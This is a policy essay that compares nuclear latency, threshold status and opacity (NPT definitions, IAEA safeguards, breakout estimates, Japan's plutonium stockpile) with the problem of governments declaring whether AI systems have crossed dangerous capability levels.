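# Nuclear latency, opacity and threshold states as analogues for declaring AI capability status

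## What it means for a state to declare a dangerous capability

A state has nuclear latency if it possesses technology it could use to make nuclear weapons, above all plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent reactor fuel, whether or not it intends to make them. Scholars differ on exactly what the term covers. A threshold state is closer to having a weapon. It could make a nuclear explosive within months of deciding to, but has not done so. Opacity is a lasting policy of neither confirming nor denying a weapon that others believe exists. Governments in any of these positions must decide what to tell their neighbours, their allies and international inspectors. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment count some thirty states that explored getting nuclear weapons, or the option of them, between the 1950s and the 1980s. Most stopped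 before getting weapons or reversed course.

Artificial intelligence (AI) may soon put governments in a comparable position. If an AI system built in one country becomes able to break into well-defended computer networks, or to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, that country's government will have to decide whether to say so, and other governments will have to decide whether to believe what it says.

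### Counts and statuses

The best-known arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on counting weapons. Under New START, signed in 2010, each side could deploy at most 1,550 warheads, and the two sides exchanged figures for their missiles, bombers and launchers. These figures describe objects, so an inspector can check them by visiting a base and counting silos, and a declaration that is off by two launchers in several hundred is still nearly right.

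A declared status is a yes-or-no answer to whether a state has crossed a capability line. Its meaning depends on where the line is and what would show that a state had crossed it, so two governments may agree on every physical fact and still disagree about the answer.

States have reason to declare AI capabilities as a status rather than a number, because outsiders learn little from a count of AI systems. Anyone with a trained system's files can copy them and, with enough computers, have a thousand copies running in an afternoon, so a count may be out of date within a day. The count also doesn't measure what the systems can do, since a thousand copies of a weak system may fail at a task that a single strong one finishes. Counting chips and data centres instead would help governments estimate what a country could do with AI, but it wouldn't establish what the country has done, because the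 same hardware can run a translation service or a hacking tool.

Declaring an AI capability status requires a threshold. The usual proposal is a dangerous capability level, which is a defined degree of ability in an area such as cyberattack or weapons assistance at which extra safeguards are meant to apply. Several AI companies have published such levels for their own systems. Testers run a capability evaluation to judge whether a system has reached one. For example, a government might set the level at breaking into a professionally defended company network without human help. Testers would build twenty such networks, sealed off from the internet, and agree that five break-ins will count as reaching the level. They would then give the system a day on each network. If it broke into seven, it would have reached the level.

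If the system had managed two, a "no" would be less certain than it looks. The system might lack the ability, or the testers might have given it poor tools or too little time. Better tools next month might turn that "no" into a "yes" even if the system stayed the same.

### How uranium becomes a bomb

Nuclear status depends on material that inspectors can weigh, although it too can sound like a plain yes or no. A nuclear explosive needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state has to make either one in large, specialised plants.

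The uranium route begins with ore. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the same element with a different atomic weight) that splits readily enough to sustain an explosion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, gives these figures in its glossary of inspection terms (2022). Mills concentrate the ore into a powder called yellowcake, which a chemical plant converts into a gas. Rows of fast-spinning centrifuges then enrich the uranium by separating the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest, and each pass raises its share a little. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons-grade means about 90 per cent, according to *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore institute. The IAEA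 classes uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent upwards. To make a bomb, engineers turn the enriched product into metal, shape it, and build around it the parts that set off the chain reaction.

This is awkward because low and high enrichment need much the same machines. A plant that enriches uranium to 4 per cent can enrich it further if its operators feed the product back through. As the RSIS commentary points out, Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons, and each is latent in the sense above.

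Plutonium barely occurs in nature. It forms in a working reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The used fuel is highly radioactive and contains plutonium mixed with uranium and waste products. Reprocessing separates them chemically. Operators dissolve the fuel, extract the uranium and plutonium, and purify each. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book* (2019), a handbook from a Vienna training centre, lists three uses for the recovered plutonium: fuel for breeder reactors, mixed uranium-plutonium fuel and, if its mix of isotopes is suitable, weapons.

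The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and both figures allow for losses in manufacture. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains that much uranium-235, as does 125 kg enriched to 20 per cent.

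Moore (2025) argues in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that a bomb can require less material than the significant quantity, which people often mistake for the minimum. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's. If the agency adopted the lower figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and member states that already underfund inspections would have to pay for the extra visits. So even the firmest number in the nuclear field is partly a convention, which governments keep for reasons of cost as well as physics. Anyone setting a threshold for AI should expect similar bargaining, with fewer physical facts to constrain it.

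### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Its eleven articles, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divide members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand their weapons to anyone or help others to make them. All other members promise in Article II not to receive nuclear weapons, "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, or seek help in making them, and in Article III they accept inspection. Article IV affirms all members' right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article X allows any member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

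The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty draws a clear line between its two classes of members, based on legal status. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five members qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The negotiators chose a public event that nobody could fake or quietly repeat, and a date that had already passed, so nobody has to estimate a state's capability to classify it. But the definition soon stopped matching which states had exploded nuclear devices. India exploded one in 1974, tested weapons in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state, yet under the treaty it still isn't one.

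States on the other side of the line have no such clarity because the treaty does not define "manufacture", as its negotiators knew. A Soviet draft of 1965 would have banned even preparing to manufacture (Shaker, 2016). In February 1966 Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate, described manufacture as a long ladder with many rungs and asked which rung it was reasonable to block. She thought a ban on the last step alone would come too late, while a ban on the first would mean policing politicians' preliminary thinking and scientists' laboratory work. She wanted the ban to apply somewhere in the middle, but the final text does not specify where. In 1967 Switzerland told the drafters that it read the ban as excluding civilian enrichment and the extraction of plutonium.

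William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, came closest to defining the manufacture of a nuclear weapon under the Non-Proliferation Treaty when he testified to the Senate. He said that facts showing an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would making components that could only be used in a bomb. Enriching uranium or stockpiling bomb-usable material would not, provided it was part of a peaceful programme and open to inspection. The physicist James Acton sets out the testimony in *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008). He concludes that Foster's view allowed almost anything short of building a weapon, given inspection and peaceful intent, but adds that in practice nobody can establish the intent.

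Levite and Dalton go further and hold that the treaty bans neither a threshold capability nor stockpiling materials and components that would shorten the final stage of building a weapon. They seem to me too permissive about components, at least if one accepts Foster's test.

However, that test comes from one government's evidence to its own legislature and does not appear in the treaty text. Levite and Dalton argue persuasively that this gap exists because the negotiators understood that many states would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the means of making one in an emergency.

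### What a state tells the inspectors

The IAEA checks a state's declarations of nuclear material through safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections. *Treaty Verification*, a tutorial from the American non-profit NTI, describes how a national authority measures what each plant receives, produces, ships and loses, then compiles a report of the country's holdings. The state sends the report to the IAEA, whose inspectors check it. In 2024, they carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, according to the IAEA.

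In a full declaration, a state lists its nuclear material and supplies the design of each facility, then reports changes in stock, imports and exports. States that have accepted a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, also report on uranium mines, plans for developing their nuclear industry, and trade in certain equipment. The five nuclear-weapon states need not accept any of this, though all have volunteered some facilities.

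Inspectors check a state's declaration for correctness and completeness, as defined in the IAEA's guidance for states. A declaration is correct if what it reports is accurate, and complete if it omits nothing the state should have declared. Suppose a state reports 40 kg of plutonium at one plant and inspectors find 40 kg there. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if another 10 kg sits in a building that appears in no report. Weighing the plutonium at the first plant would not reveal the omission. The agency's governing board affirmed in 1992 that inspectors have the right and the duty to check for both correctness and completeness. The IAEA offers credible assurance but says absolute assurance is impossible.

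A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, but not how close it is to a bomb. Others have to infer that. The IAEA's remit covers nuclear material and related activities, and Levite and Dalton observe that no international body has a mandate to check the other ingredients, such as warhead design or missiles. The arrangement works as well as it does because no state can make a bomb without nuclear material. For AI, nobody has yet identified an ingredient that is as essential and as easy to measure.

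### Four ways to treat one's status

A government that knows its own capability can declare it truthfully, as India did in 1998. It can also make a false declaration, even if only by leaving something out. The IAEA, for example, concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations.

A state can also stay silent, either to hide a capability or to leave a suspected one unconfirmed. South Africa built a handful of nuclear weapons in secret, an approach that worked only as long as others did not know about them. Israel's government never confirms that it has nuclear weapons, but its policy of opacity depends on others believing that it does, since the weapons can deter only those who believe they exist.

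Lastly, a government can word its statements so that they fit whether or not it has a capability. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, gave an example on television in February 2024. Asked about the ability to build nuclear weapons, he compared it to a car, which needs a chassis, an engine and a gearbox. He said Iran had made the parts, but that each served its own purpose. A listener could take that as a warning or as a description of civilian industry.

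All of this assumes that the government knows whether it has the capability. Levite and Dalton note that Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein faster progress towards a weapon than was technically feasible. Even a dictator with access to every file could therefore misjudge his own programme. With AI the risk is greater, because a government may rely on a company's evaluations, and those may have missed what the system can do. The government would then be wrong to deny having the capability, even if it did so honestly.

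It is unclear whether governments would truthfully declare that AI systems under their jurisdiction had crossed a dangerous capability level, since admitting it might bring restrictions or provoke rivals and a false denial is hard to disprove. If they would not do so unprompted, it also matters what arrangements could give other states good reason to believe their declarations.

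## How nearness to a nuclear weapon is defined and measured

A government can honestly say whether it is close to a bomb only if "close" is defined. Scholars have measured closeness by the nuclear facilities a state has, by the time it would need to make a weapon, and by whether it wants one. The choice of measure determines how many states count as close, and changing the measure can reclassify a state even when nothing inside the country has changed.

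### Plants, time and purpose

The simplest approach is to check whether a state has a plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) use this test in *Almost nuclear*, where they define latency as the capacity to build nuclear weapons. They count 31 countries that met it between 1939 and 2012, 10 of which went on to acquire arsenals. The underlying list, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016), covers 253 plants. It records when each one ran, whether it had foreign help, whether it served a military purpose and whether the state may have built it in secret. The entries include both industrial enrichment plants and a laboratory-scale hot-cell facility in Algeria (a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material).

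Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, require a state to have an operational plant to count as latent, and they identify 32 such states. Ten of these obtained nuclear weapons, and another 17 had a weapons programme at some point. The other five, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain, never had a weapons programme.

Levite and Dalton define latency much more narrowly, as capabilities that a state has accumulated without meaning to create a weapons option. If a state builds the option on purpose but holds back from using it, they call that hedging. By this definition, at most five of Whitlark and Mehta's 32 states were never more than latent, and perhaps only three, because Levite and Dalton list the Netherlands and Spain among the states that explored nuclear weapons. Whitlark and Mehta also found that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity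 drove states towards latency, while energy needs generally did not. If they are right, wholly unintended latency is rare.

A fourth definition, from NSSPI, a nuclear security institute at Texas A&M University, treats latency as the effective time a state would need to develop a deliverable weapon, and includes the state's motivation in the estimate. Two countries with identical plants would then have different latencies if one wanted the bomb more, and a change of government could suddenly shorten a country's latency.

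The broad definition, based on plants, is the most practical for checking declarations because inspectors can visit a plant. However, it is a poor guide to how soon a state could build a weapon. If the definition includes purpose, a state that declares itself "merely latent" is making a claim about its motives, which inspectors cannot confirm.

### The forty countries that could build a bomb

In September 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told its member states that by some estimates 40 countries or more knew how to make nuclear weapons. If they had highly enriched uranium or plutonium, he said, the world would be relying on their good intentions. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, describes how later claims left out this condition. Greenpeace announced in 2005 that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months. Austria's government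 told an NPT meeting in 2007 that about 40 had the "technical capability".

Sagan finds a similar slip in academic work. Stephen Meyer's 1984 book *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* scored countries on industrial and technical indicators and found 34 with a latent capability in 1982. Meyer could not count specialists in explosives and electronics directly, so he checked whether a country manufactured cars, or assembled them and also made radios or televisions. Richard Stoll later extended the data and found 48 such countries for 1992, partly because he assumed that any state could buy uranium on the open market. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's data set rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, whose score was lowered by shortages of chemical engineers and nitric acid. North Korea had already separated plutonium by then, and it tested a weapon in 2006.

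According to Sagan, these studies confuse latency with self-sufficiency, which is the ability to build a weapon eventually without outside help. No nuclear-armed state has ever done that. He uses latency to mean how quickly a state could build a weapon from its current position, which depends above all on enriched uranium or plutonium. I think this objection is decisive against the long lists. It also applies to any attempt to rank countries' AI capabilities by their engineering graduates or chip purchases, which are easy to count but may be weak evidence of what a particular system can do.

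Sagan is almost as sceptical of the alternatives and concludes that any general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera". States with the same equipment differ in competence, urgency and politics, and may be trying to build different things.

### From latent to armed

Levite and Dalton place states on a continuum of nearness to a nuclear weapon, using rough estimates of time. They define a threshold state as one that could produce its first device about three to six months after its leaders decide to build a bomb.

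| Position | Time to a weapon | What the state has |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | More than two years | General technical capacity, with no weapons aim |
| Hedging | More than six months | A deliberate option that it can still reverse |
| Threshold | Three to six months | A programme for fissile material, basic weapon work and delivery options |
| Device nearly ready | Weeks | Separate components for a crude first device, and an improvised means of delivery |
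| Weapons almost ready | Hours to days | Cores and explosive packages kept apart, and not fitted to missiles or aircraft |
| Deliverable weapons | None | Assembled warheads on delivery vehicles |

The scale rests on the assumption that capability and intent rise together, but they don't have to. Levite and Dalton say that Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, but that there is little public evidence of active plans to do so. Japan's short timeline would place it at the threshold, while its apparent lack of intent would place it two rows higher in the table.

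They also set out five attributes that a threshold state has to develop:

- fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium;
- weaponisation, the work of designing and building a warhead that explodes when its owners want it to and at no other time;
- a delivery vehicle, such as a missile, that can carry the warhead;
- militarisation, which covers command, training, security and plans for use;
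- a policy for holding the option, protecting it and getting some political benefit from it.

The five need not advance together. One state may have nearly weapons-grade uranium but no warhead design, while another has the design and the missiles but no uranium. The first may be nearer to a crude device, and the second may be nearer to a usable weapon once it obtains the material. Whether each state is within six months of "the bomb" could therefore have opposite answers, depending on whether the term means a crude device or a usable weapon.

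### Judging by what a state does

One way to locate the line is to pick an activity that marks crossing it, usually a test explosion or the preparations for one, including a "cold" test, which uses no fissile material and so produces no nuclear yield. Levite and Dalton doubt that this works, and the historical cases support their doubt.

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. If a test marks the crossing of the threshold, India crossed it that day. Levite and Dalton keep India at the threshold for years afterward, because they report that it probably did not begin producing a stockpile of weapon components until some time in the 1980s or early 1990s. A country that has exploded a device can be described as months away from having one only because the test used up the device, and because a device in a shaft needs more work before an air force can carry it as a weapon.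 In 1975 an Indian minister could have said truthfully that the country had shown it could make a nuclear explosive but had no nuclear weapons.

South Africa prepared a nuclear test site before it had the fissile material for a weapon. A Soviet satellite found the site at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, where the South Africans had drilled two deep shafts, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter about the site and, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023), asked for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear-armed state from emerging. He also wrote to the British prime minister. On 19 August the US Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, laid out the American evidence in *Letter,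 US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha* (1977). A week later the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) cabled its embassies that South Africa had no intention of developing a weapon and would not conduct nuclear explosive tests of any kind in the country.

At that point South Africa had a test site but had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium. An observer who measured nearness by activity would have placed it at the threshold, while one who measured by material would have placed it well short. The United States and the Soviet Union pressed it not to test. It then built six weapons in secret during the 1980s, so anyone waiting for an explosion would have missed that it had crossed the threshold. Brazil also prepared two shafts for nuclear devices but never used them or acquired a weapon, so much the same physical evidence preceded opposite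 outcomes in the two countries.

Making the components is a less visible activity. Pakistan reportedly began to manufacture weapons in the early 1990s but kept the cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart. People call such a state "a screwdriver's turn away". Levite and Dalton use the phrase loosely, for a stage that takes weeks in their essay's diagram but hours or days in its text. They hold that a state with finished cores and components has arguably passed the threshold, even if it hasn't assembled them. That is sensible, since a few hours of assembly make little difference to a neighbour. But the state's government can still truthfully say that it has no assembled nuclear weapon, so a useful declaration form would have to ask about components.

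Levite and Dalton add that a public statement that a state has all the ingredients for a weapon could count as moving beyond the threshold. A threshold state that truthfully described its position might therefore seem to others to have moved beyond the threshold.

### Judging by what a state has: a breakout calculation

The other way to define the threshold is to measure a state's capabilities, usually as breakout time, which is the estimated time between deciding to build a bomb and having enough weapons-grade material for one. Analysts focus on the material because it is the hardest ingredient to get and the easiest to quantify.

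In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it.

The verified stock of 432.9 kg, enriched to 60 per cent, contained about 260 kg of uranium-235. The agency's significant quantity is 25 kg, so Iran had enough for ten bombs. The Associated Press (2025) also reported that the stockpile could allow as many as ten. Uranium at 60 per cent already counts as highly enriched, so Iran possessed ten significant quantities without any further work, and its breakout time by that standard was zero.

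Most breakout estimates assume that the state would first enrich the uranium to about 90 per cent. Centrifuges split uranium into a more enriched product and a less enriched waste stream, which carries away some of the uranium-235. If the waste is still 20 per cent uranium-235, each kilogram of 60 per cent uranium yields (60 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or 0.57 kg, of weapons-grade product. The whole stock would give about 247 kg. One bomb's worth at this enrichment is about 28 kg, so the stock would be enough for eight bombs rather than ten, with most of the material for a ninth left over.

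The time depends on how much enrichment work remains, which engineers measure in separative work units. By the standard formula, the first bomb's worth would take about 62 units starting from Iran's 60 per cent uranium, compared with about 5,400 starting from natural uranium, if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Roughly 99 per cent of the work is therefore done by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent, even though 60 is only two-thirds of the 90 per cent target. A hall of 1,000 centrifuges, each providing five units a year, would need four to five days to produce the first bomb's worth from the 60 per cent stock and about 13 months to produce it from natural uranium.

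These results are less firm than they look because they depend on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the American environmental group NRDC, argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. The same verified Iranian stock would then count as about 83 bombs' worth rather than ten.

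### What the number leaves out

A breakout time ends when the state has the material. The IAEA publishes conversion times, which estimate how long a state would then need to turn different materials into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The estimates are seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Adding three weeks to the five days above gives less than a month. But the IAEA's estimates assume that the state has built every facility it needs, practised the processes, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts. They also exclude the time to assemble the device.

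If a state has not done this work, the delay can be far longer. Sagan describes a 2006 study in which Robert Harney and colleagues broke the building of a first uranium bomb into 196 tasks. They estimated that a state with only a prototype enrichment plant would need 216 weeks, or about four years, to produce its first weapon. That includes enriching the uranium, which Iran had mostly done by 2025. Sagan thinks the figure may be too long, because it assumes careful American-style testing, allows 40 weeks to finalise the design, and gives the state no secret head start. Even so, much of the gap between a month and four years comes from work on the weapon itself, which is the hardest part for outsiders to see.

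Estimates grow longer still when they include a means of delivery. Sagan notes that outside observers often gave Japan six months to a year. An internal Japanese government study after North Korea's 2006 test reportedly estimated three to five years. It assumed that Japan would build a breeder reactor, expand its reprocessing plant and develop a prototype warhead small enough for a missile. Both estimates could be right, since they describe different products.

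The calculation also assumes that outsiders know what the state has and where it is. A state might instead "sneak out", using hidden plants. Levite and Dalton expect this to take longer than an open dash, but other governments might not know when it had begun. In Iran, the IAEA had been unable to track centrifuge production since at least June 2022, when the government removed the agency's monitoring equipment. After the 2025 strikes the agency also lost track of the uranium, and in November the Associated Press reported that inspectors still could not verify the stockpile. Any estimate of breakout time after the strikes therefore relied on an old inventory and a guess about how many centrifuges still worked.

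Finally, the time is measured from a government's decision to go ahead, and the calculation does not indicate whether the government will make that decision. When the IAEA maps the routes by which a state could acquire bomb material, it deliberately makes no judgement about whether the state intends to follow them. Yet Levite and Dalton observe that once Iran had reached the threshold, American assessments of the danger depended mainly on what its leaders wanted. The leaders themselves may not have known. Sagan, drawing on the political scientist Itty Abraham, distinguishes ambiguity, where outsiders cannot tell what a government has decided, from ambivalence, where the government has not decided. An ambivalent government, however candid, has no settled intention to declare.

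Levite and Dalton propose to narrow this gap by looking at context. Besides checking whether a declaration is correct and complete, analysts would assess compatibility, cohesion and consistency. Compatibility is whether each activity fits its stated purpose in scale and sequence. Cohesion is whether separate activities together form a known route to a weapon. Consistency is whether the programme has the ordinary features of a civilian one, such as safety and liability arrangements. Iran's 60 per cent uranium fails the compatibility test, because they see no plausible civilian use for so much of it. This is good evidence that Iran wanted the option of building a weapon, but much weaker evidence about whether it meant to build one.

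### Why honest experts disagree

Even with good information, people inside a nuclear programme and people watching from abroad tend to reach different estimates of how close it is to a weapon. Levite and Dalton attribute much of this to experience. Insiders know which machines work, but in a first programme none of them has combined material, warhead, missile and military organisation into a weapon, so they may underestimate how long that takes. Secrecy between departments can hide one team's delays from another. Insiders may also be unaware of foreign sabotage and blame bad luck for a fault that will recur.

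Outside experts usually come from countries that already have nuclear weapons, and they know what the final stages of building one involve. They tend to assume that a newcomer will work as their own laboratories did, perhaps decades ago and with more concern for safety and reliability. They see only part of the newcomer's programme, and if they know about efforts to sabotage it, they may overestimate the damage.

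Even outside estimates of the same state can differ widely, as American assessments of Israel show. In 1970, according to leaked US intelligence, Israel had enough plutonium for a weapon and parts ready for quick assembly. Seven years later *Swords from Plowshares*, an influential study led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, listed Israel among 15 states that had reactors but no fissile material outside their reactor fuel, and estimated that such states were four years from a bomb. Sagan notes that the study based its time estimates on American experience.

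Estimates of Iraq's progress towards a nuclear weapon were wrong in both directions. At least some of the scientists who overpromised to Saddam Hussein were probably telling him what he wanted to hear. The CIA had no such motive, but it underestimated the covert programme, which investigators found after the 1991 Gulf War to be much closer to a weapon than the agency had thought. So a difference between a government's account of its own status and a rival's does not by itself show that either is lying. Accounts of an AI system's capabilities could easily differ for similar reasons. Its developers know how it was built but may never have tried to attack a network with it, while a foreign intelligence service knows a great deal about attacking networks but has never had access to the system.

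## Japan: declared materials and a denied intention

Japan holds more separated plutonium than any other country without nuclear weapons. Its government publishes the amount every year and says it will never make a bomb. Inspectors can check the figures by measuring the plutonium, but they have no comparable way to check whether Japan will keep its promise.

### How the plutonium piled up

Japan has little fuel of its own, and from the 1950s its planners wanted to get as much energy as possible from imported uranium. They expected breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they burn, to use the material recovered by reprocessing spent fuel. Japan started a small reprocessing plant at Tokai in 1977, and its power companies shipped thousands of tonnes of spent fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which sets the country's plutonium policy,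 still defends reprocessing as an efficient use of resources. It estimates that 1,000 kg of spent fuel can yield about 100 kg of mixed uranium-plutonium fuel and 130 kg of reprocessed uranium fuel.

Japan never built a commercial breeder reactor. Its prototype, Monju, leaked sodium coolant in 1995 and barely ran again before the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. Japan's reactors shut down after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and few of those that have restarted can burn mixed plutonium-uranium fuel. The plutonium has therefore stayed in storage.

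Japan also needed American permission to reprocess spent fuel, because the United States had supplied much of its uranium and reactor technology. The Carter administration tried to hold back the Tokai reprocessing plant in 1977, then let it run under conditions. An agreement that took effect in 1988 replaced case-by-case approval with advance consent to reprocess for thirty years. The agreement has continued automatically since July 2018, and either government can end it on six months' notice. Japan's latency therefore depends partly on the consent of the United States, which does not want it to build a bomb.

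The commercial plant meant to replace Tokai is at Rokkasho, in the far north of the main island. Construction began in 1993, and the operator planned to finish in 1997. In August 2024 it postponed completion for the twenty-seventh time, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. The operator finished its explanations to the safety regulator in June 2026, according to the Saitama Shimbun's *Japan Nuclear Fuel Ends Explanations in Reprocessing Review* (2026). But that September, a Japan Times article reposted as nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reported no clear path forward for the fuel cycle. Rokkasho has so far separated plutonium only in trials, although the RSIS commentary describes it as operating.

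At full capacity, the Rokkasho reprocessing plant would separate roughly 7 tonnes of plutonium a year, or nearly 900 significant quantities. The government nonetheless counts on it to shrink the stockpile. According to NEI Magazine's *Japan Updates MOX Fuel Plans* (2025), the reduction depends on both the reprocessing plant and a neighbouring factory that would turn plutonium into reactor fuel. The stockpile would grow if the reprocessing plant ran well but the fuel factory did not.

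### Forty-four tonnes, and what they amount to

The latest full account is the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), which covers the end of 2025. The last column below shows its figures divided by 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, and rounded to the nearest ten.

| Where the plutonium is | Kilograms | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: reprocessing plants | 3,781 | 470 |
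| Japan: fuel fabrication plant | 3,907 | 490 |
| Japan: reactors and research sites | 2,224 | 280 |
| **Total in Japan** | **9,911** | **1,240** |
| United Kingdom | 21,693 | 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 | 1,600 |
| **Total abroad** | **34,481** | **4,310** |
| **Total** | **44,392** | **5,550** |

The total has barely changed since. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected it to be about 44.4 tonnes at the end of March 2026, because nobody was separating or using plutonium.

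Japan could not make 5,550 bombs from this plutonium, because more than three-quarters of it is in Europe and generally returns to Japan only as finished reactor fuel. One such shipment, carrying about 1.3 tonnes of plutonium from France to the Takahama power station, arrived in 2025. It raised the stock inside Japan by 15 per cent, or about 160 significant quantities, in a year when Japan separated no plutonium and the total it owned stayed the same. A neighbour watching only the domestic figure would have mistaken this fuel delivery for a sharp increase in latency.

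The plutonium would also need processing before it could be used in a weapon. About 7 tonnes of the domestic stock is mixed-oxide powder and similar material, and most of the rest is in finished fuel. Weapon makers would have to separate the plutonium from the uranium again and turn it into metal. The IAEA estimates that this would take one to three weeks if the facilities were ready.

A weapon designer would also prefer plutonium with a higher share of plutonium-239. The isotopes that split most readily, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, make up 67 per cent of Japan's domestic stock, whereas weapons-grade plutonium is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239. Reactor plutonium gives off more heat and more stray neutrons, and the neutrons can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. This makes a reliable bomb harder to design, though not impossible. In 1962 the United States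 exploded a device made with what it called reactor-grade plutonium, and the IAEA applies its 8 kg figure to reactor plutonium as well.

Other adjustments raise the number. At 4 kg per weapon, the figure the US Department of Energy uses, the domestic stock would be enough for about 2,480 bombs. The choice of figure hardly affects whether Japan has enough plutonium, because a tenth of that stock would supply more than a hundred weapons even on the IAEA's cautious measure. The constraints are therefore the warhead, the missile and the decision to build weapons.

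### What the inspectors can vouch for

In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities during 2025. According to the Cabinet Office, the agency found no sign that anyone had diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. It had therefore tested the declaration for completeness as well as correctness.

Such a conclusion rests on detailed accounting. In 2025 the measured plutonium stock at the reprocessing plants was 3.2 kg less than the accounts showed, out of about 3,780 kg. The government says such gaps can come from measurement error or from plutonium sticking to equipment. Inspectors can check that explanation by measuring again, but the public has less information. Hajime Matsukubo of the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, complains that the published tables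 became much less detailed at the end of 2022. In *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as of Dec. 31, 2024)*, Matsukubo expects them to become even more obscure if Rokkasho opens.

The IAEA's conclusion covers what happened to the material in one year, not what a future cabinet might order. A decision to build a weapon would not show up in the accounts until somebody moved plutonium. Even if Japan opened every building in the country to inspectors, it could not prove that it will never want a bomb. The RSIS commentary suggests supplementing safeguards data with intelligence and political analysis. That might produce a well-informed guess, but no one could audit it as they can audit a store of plutonium. With AI, similarly, outsiders might be able to test a claim about what a system can do, but a government's promise about how it will use the system would be harder to verify, like Japan's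 promise about the bomb.

### Three principles, one of them leaky

In December 1967, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato promised parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Parliament has reaffirmed these three non-nuclear principles in unanimous resolutions since 1971, according to the disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki, who opposes any change to them (*Joining the Nuclear Ban Treaty Is the Way to Protect the Non-Nuclear Principles*, 2026). It has never made them law. Within weeks of announcing the principles, Sato also presented them as part of a wider policy that relied on American nuclear protection, so the promise was implicitly conditional on that protection.

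The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Japan ratified in 1976, also obliges it not to possess or make nuclear weapons. The ban on letting them in is only a policy, and Japan did not keep it during the Cold War. An expert panel set up by the Foreign Ministry reported in 2010 on secret understandings that allowed American ships carrying nuclear weapons to call at Japanese ports. According to Hung (2026), in *Japan Considers Adding an Emergency Exception*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by the newspaper Sankei, Washington took "introduction" to mean stationing weapons on land, which excluded visiting ships. Tokyo read the rule differently but left the disagreement unresolved and kept telling its public that no nuclear weapons had entered. That statement could mislead without anyone falsifying a measurement, because the two governments had not settled what "introduction" meant.

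### Officials who weighed a bomb

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964. That December Sato told the American ambassador that if other countries had nuclear weapons, it was only common sense to have them oneself. While Sato publicly promised that Japan would not build nuclear weapons, academics commissioned by the Cabinet's research office secretly studied whether it could and should.

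Their report, written in two parts in 1968 and 1970, found that Japan could make a small number of plutonium weapons. It advised against doing so because an arsenal would alarm Japan's neighbours, isolate the country diplomatically and cost a great deal, without protecting a small, crowded territory against a large nuclear power. The report favoured relying on the United States instead.

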